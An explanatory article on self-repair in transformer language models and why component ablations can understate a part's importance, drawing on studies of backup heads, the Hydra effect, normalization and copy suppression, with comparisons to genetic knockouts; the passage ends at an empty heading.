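# Self-repair in neural networks and the reliability of ablation-based explanations

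## What ablations and gene knockouts are meant to show

To learn what a part of a neural network does, researchers often remove it and measure what the network can no longer do. Geneticists have used this method for much longer. They disable a gene, look at what goes wrong in the organism, and conclude that the gene's normal function is whatever has failed. Both groups have found that the rest of the system may make up for the loss, so a very important part can appear to matter little. This is called self-repair in neural networks and genetic compensation in organisms.

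Removing a part of a network is called ablation, a term from neuroscience. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) describes how neuroscientists remove brain tissue to learn its function, and applies the method to artificial networks. Ablation is far easier in artificial networks because an experimenter can switch off a part for one run and restore it undamaged for the next. It is now routine, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists several kinds of research that depend on it, including the search for the "circuit" of parts behind a given behaviour and tests of whether a model has really unlearned something.

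Ablations and gene knockouts rely on much the same inference. According to *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025), a neuron is causally important for a task if performance suffers badly without it. *Strategies to gain novel Alzheimer’s disease diagnostics and therapeutics* describes knockout animals in similar terms, noting that losing a gene's activity often changes the animal in ways that reveal what the gene does. This does not always happen. People also tend to draw the reverse conclusion, that a part has no role if removing it does no harm. Self-repair threatens this conclusion most directly.

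### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, and each layer adds its output to the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

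The layers alternate between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head copies information from the residual stream at some tokens into the stream at another, and its attention pattern is how much it takes from each. An MLP layer processes each token's stream separately. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the stream and adds back a fixed vector scaled by that number. Below, "component" means any part that an experimenter can intervene on separately: a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. GPT-2 small, the model in which researchers found some of the first examples of self-repair, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

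After the last layer comes normalization, which divides the stream by a factor proportional to its overall size. (Layers also normalize the stream before they use it.) The model then multiplies the result by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, so, very nearly, is each logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write it out in a form that comes to this:

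logit ≈ w·C₁ + w·C₂ + … + w·Cₙ + b

Here C₁ to Cₙ are the components' outputs, w is the direction in the stream that raises the token's score, and b is a constant. The formula is approximate because it treats the normalization factor as fixed for the given input.

Removing one term from this sum also changes the terms that come after it. Every later component takes the stream as its input, so removing C₃ changes the input from which the model computes C₄ and everything after it. The total therefore does not necessarily fall by exactly C₃.

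### Ways of removing a component

A component's output has to take some value during a run, so "removing" the component means replacing its output with another value, and the choice of value matters a good deal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Suppose, with invented numbers, that on this prompt one attention head adds 4 to the "Rome" logit minus the "Paris" logit, and the rest of the model adds 2. On "The Louvre is in", the head adds −4 and the rest adds −2. Over a large collection of sentences about landmarks, the head adds 1 on average.

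Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over some collection of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the value it had on another input, which might happen to be the Louvre sentence. If nothing else in the model changes, the results are these:

| Run on "The Colosseum is in" | Head adds | Rest adds | Gap, "Rome" over "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
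| Intact | +4 | +2 | +6 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Mean ablation | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Resample ablation (Louvre) | −4 | +2 | −2 |

The same head has a measured effect of 4, 3 or 8 depending on the ablation method, and the model switches to the wrong city only under resample ablation.

Zero is the simplest replacement value but the hardest to defend. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out that zero is arbitrary and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant background. Zero ablation gave them noisy results, so they used mean ablation instead. Their model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". They took the averages over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. Replacing a head's output with such an average removes the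 information about which name the head was passing on, but keeps the information that it was passing on a name. Mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the chosen inputs and keep what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, so the choice of inputs determines what is removed.

Mean and resample ablation can give quite different answers when later components respond nonlinearly. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes mean ablation as inserting an average activation, and resample ablation as averaging the effects of many separate insertions. If a head adds +4 on half of all inputs and −4 on the other half, mean ablation inserts 0, a value the head never produces in normal use. Resample ablation inserts either +4 or −4, and researchers repeat it with many other inputs because a single draw is not very informative.

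The experimenter can also choose the other input so that it differs from the first in only one respect. Here the Colosseum prompt is called clean and the Louvre prompt corrupted. Noising puts the head's corrupted value into the clean run, as in the last row of the table. Denoising puts the clean value into the corrupted run. The gap then starts at −6, the head's contribution changes from −4 to +4, and the gap ends at +2, so the model now places the Louvre in Rome. Noising tests whether the clean value is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The difference between the prompts determines what either test can find. If the second prompt were "Il Colosseo è dentro", as Heimersheim and Nanda note, the same procedure would locate the parts that track the language of the sentence and could miss the parts that recall the city.

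In the invented example, noising and denoising both move the gap by 8, but only because the components' contributions add. Heimersheim and Nanda show how this symmetry fails with two components, A and B, that feed a third, C. If C needs both inputs, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one restores nothing, because the other is still corrupted. If C can work from either input, noising only one does no visible damage, because the other still carries the clean value, and denoising either one restores the answer. They suggest thinking of backup components roughly as the second case. An experimenter who breaks only one component at a time could therefore see no damage from A or B and leave both out of the explanation.

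### Genes, knockouts and knockdowns

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a product, usually a protein. The cell copies the gene into RNA and uses that copy to build the protein. According to NHGRI's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* (2022), this one-way flow from DNA to RNA to protein is traditionally called the central dogma of molecular biology. Proteins do much of a cell's work, so a change in a gene can alter the organism's phenotype, meaning its observable traits, such as body shape and blood chemistry.

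We can sometimes infer what a gene does from a disease caused by its loss, without running an experiment. A person who inherits a mutated copy of the gene *CFTR* from each parent develops cystic fibrosis, in which mucus builds up in the lungs, pancreas and other organs. We can reasonably conclude that working *CFTR* helps prevent this buildup.

A knockout causes such a loss deliberately, by permanently changing the DNA so that the gene no longer functions. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017) use the verb "ablate" to define it in *Genetic compensation*. A knockdown leaves the gene intact but reduces the amount of working RNA or protein made from it. In zebrafish, biologists often do this with morpholinos, short synthetic molecules that interfere with the processing of a gene's RNA or stop the cell from making protein from it. The effect wears off, and morpholinos can also act on something other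 than their target. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* lists small heads and eyes among the defects this causes.

Paralogs, which are genes that arose by duplication from the same parental gene, are the most obvious candidates for making up for a lost gene. According to *Non-redundant roles for paralogous proteins in the yeast glucose-sensing pathway*, one of the duplicates usually stops working eventually, but when both survive, they may divide the original gene's functions between them or take on new ones. Some pairs still overlap enough for one to cover for the other. Knocking out one gene from such a pair may leave the organism looking normal, just as breaking A did when B could do the same work.

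### How the comparison entered interpretability

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential study of language models, describes its ablations as "loosely similar to a genetic 'knockout' experiment". The researchers were studying why transformers predict tokens better late in a text than early in it, and they suspected induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed it, so after one "Mr Dursley", the next "Mr" makes "Dursley" more likely. The researchers ran more than 50,000 ablations on small models, setting one head's contribution to zero each time. In small models without MLP layers, almost all of the improvement over the course of a text depended on the induction heads.

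Such a result takes a lot of interpretation, as the details show. Olsson and colleagues ran the model once and recorded every attention pattern, then ran it again with one head set to zero and all the attention patterns forced to match the recording. Later heads could still pass on altered information, but they could not redirect their attention in response to the ablation. Ablating most of the *other* heads raised the model's score for learning from context, which Olsson and colleagues explained by how the score is calculated rather than by those heads having interfered with such learning. The score compares predictions late in a text with predictions early in it, and some tokens are predictable both from general knowledge of language and from the preceding text. If an ablation damages the model's general knowledge of language, the preceding text has more left to contribute, so the score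 goes up although the model as a whole may have got worse.

They were cautious about models with MLP layers and gave two reasons in a footnote. Ablating a head might shift the input to some neurons far enough to "break" them, even if the head had no meaningful role. Or an MLP layer might rely on two heads but work reasonably well with one, in which case ablating either head would understate that head's importance. The rest of the field kept the genetic term but mostly dropped the qualifier "loosely". Wang and colleagues called their own ablations knockouts later the same year, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, gives "knockout" as another name for ablation.

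### The argument

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give the comparison a formal statement. The importance of a component A in a model M is

Δ(M, A) = P(M without A) − P(M)

where P is the model's average error on a task, so that a larger Δ means more damage. They require that the ablated model differ from the original only in the value of A, with all its other parts held fixed. Wang and colleagues say much the same of a knockout, which should turn off the chosen parts and keep every other computation. Spelled out, the reasoning from an ablation to a claim about a component has three steps:

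1. The intervention removes only the component.
2. Everything else goes on as before.
3. So the change in the output measures the component's contribution.

The second premise is easy to accept because it is always true in one sense. An ablation doesn't change the model's weights, so every later component applies the same rule to its input as before. But the conclusion also requires the later components to produce the same *outputs* as before, and they may not, because their input has changed. In self-repair, their outputs change in a way that offsets the loss. In the Colosseum example with zero ablation, if the rest of the model adds 5 where it used to add 2, the gap falls only from 6 to 5, and a head that was supplying 4 appears to supply 1. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes how a circuit that correctly explains the intact model can therefore be incomplete under the intervention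 that researchers use to test it.

The first premise fails if the ablation has side effects. Besides removing information, the replacement value may, for instance, feed later components a false signal or a combination of signals that never occurred in training, which Li and Janson call spoofing. If that lowers the rest of the model's contribution from +2 to −1, the gap falls from 6 to −1, and the head appears to supply 7.

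In this example, repair lowers the measured damage and side effects raise it, and both can occur in one experiment. If repair lowered the damage by 3 and a side effect raised it by 3, the measured damage would be 4. That is the right answer for the head, but the measurement would not show that the two errors had happened to cancel.

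## Self-repair: what it is and how it is measured

To measure how much of a component's loss the rest of the model makes up for, researchers compare how much the component contributes to the answer in the intact model with how much the answer weakens when they remove it. In the Colosseum example with repair, the head contributed 4, but removing it reduced the gap by only 1 because later components made up the other 3. A real model has hundreds of components that feed into one another, so both numbers need exact definitions.

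### Direct and total effect

*The Hydra Effect* sets out definitions for neural networks that come from causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. For a given input and one possible next token, Y is that token's logit in the intact model. The experimenter replaces a component's natural output, c, with c′.

The total effect of the replacement is the change in the logit when all later components are free to respond:

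total effect = Y(c′, later components respond) − Y

To isolate the component's own contribution, the experimenter instead holds every later component at the output it had in the intact run. The logit then changes by

Y(c′, later components held) − Y = w·c′ − w·c

As before, w is the direction in the residual stream that raises the token's score. The component's direct effect is w·c, so the right-hand side is the change in that effect. Researchers can calculate w·c without ablating anything, because it is the component's term in the sum that makes up the logit.

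A component's total and direct effects can differ greatly. For example, if an early attention head's output determines which name later heads copy, its total effect is large but its direct effect is close to zero. A component has a direct effect only through what it writes at the last token, because the model makes its prediction from the residual stream there. What it writes at earlier tokens can affect that prediction only through later attention heads.

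Ablating a component often does less damage than its direct effect suggests. We would expect at least as much damage, because the model loses the component's own contribution and may also lose the contributions of other components that depend on it.

### Calculating self-repair

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the ablation's total effect on the logit of the correct next token, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. In the paper's example, an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which does not specifically raise this token's logit, so the new direct effect is close to zero and ΔDE is about −0.5. The logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the head's original direct effect.

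The same head could have given other results. The second row below is Rushing and Nanda's case, and the rest are invented:

| Change in the logit | Self-repair | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | Nothing made up for the head |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Complete repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overshoot: the model does better without the head |
| −0.9 | −0.4 | Downstream breakage |

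In the last row, later components did worse because the head was missing, so the logit fell by more than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as self-repair. But if a head lowers the correct token's logit, a negative value means that the rest of the model compensated for its removal. For example, if such a head has a direct effect of −0.5 and removing it raises the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.3.

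Before making these calculations, Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary from every logit. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, so a uniform rise should not be counted as repair. Studies that measure the difference between two logits, such as "Rome" minus "Paris", avoid this problem because a uniform rise cancels out.

Self-repair is also a net figure. Because the logit is a sum, the 0.3 in the example is the total change in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, plus a contribution from the final normalization. Later components might together have added 0.3, or some might have added 0.8 while others, which had relied on the missing head, added 0.5 less than before. The formula gives 0.3 in both cases, so the model may have changed a lot even when the value is small.

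### Redundancy, retraining and routine correction

A model can also keep answering correctly after an ablation because of redundancy, without any self-repair. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the gap between "Rome" and "Paris", and nothing else contributes. Removing one head lowers the gap from 6 to 3. Self-repair is zero because the other head does exactly what it did before. The model still answers "Rome", so a test that only counted correct answers would show no damage.

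The earlier example of components A and B, either of which is enough for C, is a purer case of redundancy. If A acts only through C, self-repair is zero here too, because A has no direct effect to lose. Ablating A is as misleading as it would be under complete self-repair, but the formula's value of zero does not reveal this. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge a strong limitation of this kind in their work, which covers the repair of a head's direct effects but not of its other effects.

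Self-repair also differs from recovery through retraining. Engineers who prune a network to make it smaller often train it further, and its performance may recover because the training has changed its weights. An ablation does not change the weights, so the later components return to their usual outputs the next time the network runs intact.

Later layers often undo part of what earlier layers have written, even in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to point partly against the output of the layer before. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Self-repair is defined by comparing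 an ablated run with an intact one, so this correction is not itself self-repair, but the two may be connected. Patrawala and colleagues also found that a layer corrects less when the previous layer writes less. Removing the earlier output should therefore remove some of the correction, and the formula would count that as repair. However, they did not find the pattern in GPT-2, and the study of self-repair began with GPT-2 small.

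### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022 while checking whether they had missed anything. They were studying indirect object identification (IOI), the task described earlier in which the model has to answer "Mary" and not "John". They generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random, and scored the model by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences and gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

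Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads with a direct effect on the score. For each head, they replaced its output with the one it produced on a sentence with three unrelated names, and held all the other heads at their natural outputs. The MLP layers could still respond, so this "direct" effect is slightly broader than the one defined above. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 strongly supported the correct name. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers, because they attend to a name and copy it to the output. On average, 59% of their attention at the last token went to the correct name. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lowered the logit of the name they attended to.

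Removing all three name movers lowered the score by only 5%, even though these heads had seemed to produce the answer. When Wang and colleagues measured direct effects again in the ablated model, the main contributors were now heads that had contributed little before. They called eight of these backup name movers. The two heads that had opposed the correct name also changed: 10.7 now supported it, and the other opposed it less.

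The eight backup heads are a varied group. Wang and colleagues kept the heads that belonged to no other class in their circuit and whose effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. In the intact model, only four of the eight behaved much like name movers, and they did so weakly. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and the last two attended mainly to John, the wrong answer.

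The 5% figure is a total effect, so on its own it does not show how much the model repaired. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a new, more informative measurement on different prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the score from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, an increase of 1.11. Removing the name movers again while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run lowered the score by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups were supporting the answer. This further drop is only about half of the backups' 1.11 increase, perhaps because other components responded differently once the backups could not change.

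### Whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

All of this concerned one narrow task in a small model, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random. In *The Hydra Effect*, a team at Google DeepMind looked for the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters that had been trained without dropout. The team gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of the intact model's most likely token for each prompt.

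"The Hydra Effect" ablated whole attention layers and MLP layers, one at a time, instead of single heads, using replacement outputs from 15 other prompts for each ablation. For most prompts and layers, the ablation did less damage than the layer's direct effect implied. In all but the late layers, the two measures were also only weakly related, so a large direct contribution to the answer did not reliably mean that ablating the layer would do much damage.

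To find the source of the difference, the team recalculated the direct effect of every later layer in the run with a layer removed. When they removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the contributions of most other attention layers hardly changed. The team named the paper after the Hydra of Greek myth, which grew new heads when it lost one. They concede that the comparison is loose, because sometimes only one layer contributes more, and the output still gets worse on average.

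They then added up the changes in all the later layers and compared the total with the direct effect the model had lost. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, the response explained 92% of the variance across prompts, which measures how predictable the response was, not how complete. If later layers restored exactly half of every loss, the response would explain 100% of the variance but repair only 50% of the loss. On average, the repair was smaller than the loss at every layer past the thirteenth.

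The pattern did not hold in the early layers or the last few. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so self-repair had little to restore. When one of the last few layers was ablated, little of the model remained downstream to respond.

The 70% figure also comes from ablating an entire attention layer on prompts that all ask for a fact. Smaller ablations or more varied text might have given simpler results.

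### Single heads on ordinary text

In 2024, Rushing and Nanda tested for self-repair by ablating single heads in models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. They used general text instead of a purpose-built task. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from The Pile, the model's training dataset. On each token, they measured every head's direct effect, resample-ablated that head, and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token.

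A head contributes little on most tokens, so an average over all tokens would mostly cover cases with nothing to repair. For their comparison across models, Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its highest direct effect. These averages may not hold for the other 98% of tokens.

Many attention heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in models of different sizes and families. The repair was usually partial, so removing a head still caused a small but noticeable drop. Even heads in Pythia-1B's last layer showed some self-repair. No later head or MLP layer could compensate for their loss, so only the final normalization could have done so.

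Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varied a good deal between heads in the same layer and between tokens for the same head. They write that a claim such as "70% of the direct effect of every late head is repaired" is plainly false. On some tokens the model compensated for almost none of the lost effect. On others it overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose when they removed a head that had been supporting it. One head in Pythia-410M, L20H14, had substantial direct effects on many tokens, but these effects did not clearly predict how the logit would change when the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that induction heads do not seem to be repaired.

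This variation makes it hard to summarize self-repair as a percentage. If a head has a direct effect of 0.01 on some token and later components shift by 0.2, the repair is 2,000%, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. When Rushing and Nanda estimated how much of a head's direct effect normalization alone restores, they had to limit each token's figure to between 0 and 100%. They got about 30%, which they advise treating as a sign that the effect exists and not as a precise quantity. Comparing repair in logits is safer, as is averaging the repair and the direct effect separately before dividing.

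### Does partial repair hide important components?

Even if ablations understate what components contribute, Rushing and Nanda think the danger to research that depends on them is smaller than it looks, at least for the search for circuits. A circuit search only has to decide whether each component belongs in the circuit, and does not need its exact effect. Importance is also extremely heavy-tailed, meaning that a few components have very large effects and most have almost none.

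For example, suppose that three heads contribute 3, 1.5 and 0.8 to an answer, that a hundred others contribute less than 0.02 each, and that the researcher keeps every head whose removal causes a loss of at least 0.1. If the model repairs 70% of each loss, the three heads appear to contribute 0.9, 0.45 and 0.24. These measurements are far too low, but the researcher still picks the same three heads. The DeepMind team had made a similar point about automated searches, which still have some effect to detect as long as repair is incomplete.

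The argument is sound for components with large effects and moderate repair, but Rushing and Nanda themselves name cases where it fails, including borderline components. With the same threshold of 0.1, the circuit excludes a head that contributes 0.3 if the model repairs 80% of its loss, because removing the head then has a measured effect of only 0.06. The circuit includes a head that contributes 0.12 and gets no repair, even though that head is less important. This depends on repair differing between components, which Rushing and Nanda found it does.

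In the other case, repair is complete or more than complete. They expect this on certain narrow tasks, and circuit research mostly studies narrow tasks because a researcher needs many similar inputs with a clear right answer. IOI comes close to complete repair, since removing its three most important heads together lowers the model's score by only 5%. Wang and colleagues identified these heads, the name movers, by measuring direct effects. If they had relied on the damage from removing the heads, they might have thought them fairly unimportant.

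The argument also has a gap that Rushing and Nanda do not discuss. It covers components whose loss the model repairs, but it does not help find the components that do the repairing. A backup contributes little in the intact model, so it sits among the many components with small effects, and the heavy tail makes it easier to discard. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the damage from removing each one alone, and a documented backup outranked a randomly chosen other head only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

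Whether it matters that a circuit omits backup heads depends on what the circuit is for. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler IOI circuit that left out the backups and the opposing heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model's score, so by that standard it was a good explanation. But when they removed heads from both, the full model often kept working and the simple circuit did not. The simple circuit may be enough for a researcher who wants to know how the intact model gets its answer, but not for one who wants to predict what the model will do after losing its name movers.

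### Larger and newer models

Most early measurements came from a single model or from averages over very different heads, so they could not show whether self-repair changes as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) returned to the IOI task to test this. They used six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order.

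Removing the same number of heads from each model would not have been a fair test, since the heads contribute different amounts. Gupta and colleagues instead removed as much as it took to eliminate roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution, starting with the heads that gave the correct name the most support. They chose the heads on one set of sentences and took the measurements on 2,000 new ones. The last column below is the repair divided by the direct contribution lost, calculated from their averages:

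| Pythia model | Direct contribution lost | Fall in the score | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative fall means the score rose. In the three smaller models, the repair more than made up for the loss, so someone relying on ablation would have concluded that these heads slightly harmed an answer they in fact supported. Heavy tails cannot justify that conclusion. In the three larger models, between half and two thirds of the loss reached the output.

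The trend also appeared when Gupta and colleagues degraded the heads by storing their weights at 4-bit precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run, instead of zeroing them. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose, though not steadily, from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest. In the OPT family, it rose from 41% to 98%. Under ablation, however, even the largest OPT model they tested showed substantial repair.

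The evidence is too limited to conclude that self-repair fades in large models. Chinchilla 7B restored about 70% of the lost logit in its middle layers, while Pythia-6.9B, which is almost the same size, restored 32%. The two studies differ in the task, in what they removed and in how they replaced it, and any of these could account for the difference. Pythia-12B is also small by current standards.

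Moreover, the low figures for large models are net figures. After the ablation in the 12B model, the direct contributions of the remaining attention heads rose by a net 0.07, excluding two heads that suppress the correct name. When Gupta and colleagues then held 34 of the remaining heads, which had accounted for most of the positive response, at their outputs from the intact run, the damage grew by 0.30. These heads had evidently been offsetting more of the damage than the net figure suggested. Other heads may have changed in the opposite direction and cancelled part of their contribution, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

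Ahmad and colleagues object to how self-repair is measured and to the word "repair". They argue that reading a component's contribution directly from the logits becomes less reliable the further the component is from the output, which would explain why researchers have found compensating components only in late layers. They measured total effects instead. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, they identified one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's judgement of whether a statement was true. They then gradually weakened the signal in those neurons, measuring at each step how much the answer depended on later components.

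Many of these later components pushed against the correct answer in the intact model. They pushed less as the signal weakened, and some began to push toward the answer when Ahmad and colleagues reversed the signal strongly enough. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change in the signal, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to it. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that damage weakens an opposing force that was already present, rather than switching anything on.

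Rushing and Nanda had already become wary of the word for a similar reason. They assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose until they found that part of the effect was a by-product of normalization. The definition of self-repair only compares the outputs of two runs, so it does not establish why the later components changed. Ahmad and colleagues' main evidence also comes from a single true-or-false task, with one answer token per prompt.

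## What makes later components compensate within one run

### Normalization

Some self-repair comes from the final normalization and requires no response from later components. The normalization divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's size. Removing a component's output usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the output.

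The simplest case is an attention head with no components after it. (In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP in a layer read the same input, so nothing comes after a head in the last layer.) Let "logit" be the correct token's logit in the intact run, and ΔDE the change in the head's direct effect. If S stayed the same, the new logit would be logit + ΔDE. But the ablation changes the factor from S to S′, so the new logit is

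(S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE)

Subtracting the original logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose S/S′ is 1.02, the logit is 15, and the ablation reduces the head's direct effect from 0.5 to zero. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.29.

This repair is 2% of the 14.5 that remains after the ablation, so it hardly depends on how much the head contributed. A head with a direct effect of only 0.2 would get about 0.30 of repair, and removing it would *raise* the logit by about 0.10. The model's output really does change, because rescaling widens every gap between logits by 2% and makes the model slightly more confident.

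Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream shrinks because components' outputs tend to point in similar directions, especially when many of them support the same token. Removing one of these outputs shortens the sum, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to point the same way. They checked this on the tokens where a last-layer head in Pythia-160M contributed most. S was larger than S′ on 91% of them under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

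They estimate that normalization restores about 30% of a head's direct effect, but they capped each token's figure at 100%. As they note, the estimate may therefore partly reflect normalization making up for the whole loss on 30% of tokens. They also sometimes describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a model repairs 60% of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is half of the repair.

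Gupta and colleagues found a smaller role for normalization on the IOI task. In their six Pythia models, it restored between 1% and 15% of the contribution they removed, even though they used zero ablation. The difference may be partly because they measured the logit gap between two names, which averaged 4 to 5 logits, and a 2% increase adds much less to 4 logits than to 15.

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in the three neurons they checked. However, they replaced a signal with its opposite instead of deleting it. This replacement does not necessarily shrink the residual stream, and they caution that the result does not carry over to deletion.

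### Released erasure

Later components often cancel part of what an earlier component writes. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a component P adds x to a logit, and a later component N, which depends on P's output, adds −0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. If an experimenter zero-ablates P, N may have nothing left to cancel. The logit then falls by only 0.3x, although P's direct effect was x, and the remaining 0.7x counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call the cancelling "erasure" and its disappearance "anti-erasure".

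This happens only if N depends on P. If P and N both depend on some earlier component instead, ablating P doesn't change N's contribution of −0.7x, so the logit falls by the full x.

When erasure is the cause, the ablation gives a fair picture of how much difference P makes, and P's direct effect is misleading. *The Hydra Effect* uses a toy model to distinguish erasure from backup. The output is x plus a later response, and x normally has the value u. In the erasure case, the response is always −x, so the output is 0 whether or not x is there. In the backup case, the response is 0 when x is intact and u when x is missing, so the output is always u. Removing x has no effect in either case, even though x contributed nothing to the output under erasure and had been supplying all of it in the backup case.

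Chinchilla 7B showed both kinds of response. Its late MLP layers lowered the logit of the model's preferred token, and they lowered it less when the DeepMind team removed an attention layer that supported that token. After ablations in early layers, later attention layers accounted for much more of the response than MLP layers did. When the team ablated layer 23, where the response was most predictable, almost all of it came from MLP layers erasing less. The comparison to a Hydra growing new heads therefore fits the early ablations better than the one at layer 23.

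Rushing and Nanda traced anti-erasure to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M. On each token where that layer repaired the most, they picked out the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron usually opposed the correct token in the intact run and opposed it less after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole supported the token.

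A few neurons can do much of the compensating. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, yet a single neuron made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases Rushing and Nanda examined. All of these cases were tokens on which the head contributed a lot. The neurons responsible vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens.

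Other neurons also affect the repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change by small amounts that partly cancel out, so the top few neurons can together repair more than the whole layer does.

### Copy suppression

The best-understood example of erasure is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that lower the logit of the correct name in the IOI task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that it does much the same thing in ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a repeat of "love". Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that token's logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. When they deleted everything else the head did, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text.

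In the IOI task, the name movers raise the logit of "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that logit. Without the name movers, the earlier layers predict "Mary" less strongly, so 10.7 suppresses it less. When McDougall and colleagues removed all three name movers and added up the changes in later direct effects, the two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

Suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 is ablated, the copied token is still strongly predicted when the residual stream reaches 11.10, the other suppressing head. Head 11.10 then suppresses the token more, so this repair keeps the token's logit down.

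Releasing suppression can restore only as much as the suppressing heads were taking away. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, Gupta and colleagues found that these heads reduced the gap between the names by 0.41 logits. Removing the ten strongest name movers released 0.32 logits of this suppression, so removing more name movers could release only a little more.

Simple release does not fully explain why head 10.7 in GPT-2 small went from opposing the correct name to supporting it, as Wang and colleagues observed. McDougall and colleagues found that without the name movers' signal, the suppressing heads attend about equally to both names. These heads then lower both names' logits by similar amounts and hardly change the difference between them. If head 10.7 attended slightly more to "John" than to "Mary", it would lower the logit for "John" more, and the score would count this as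 support for "Mary".

### Backup heads

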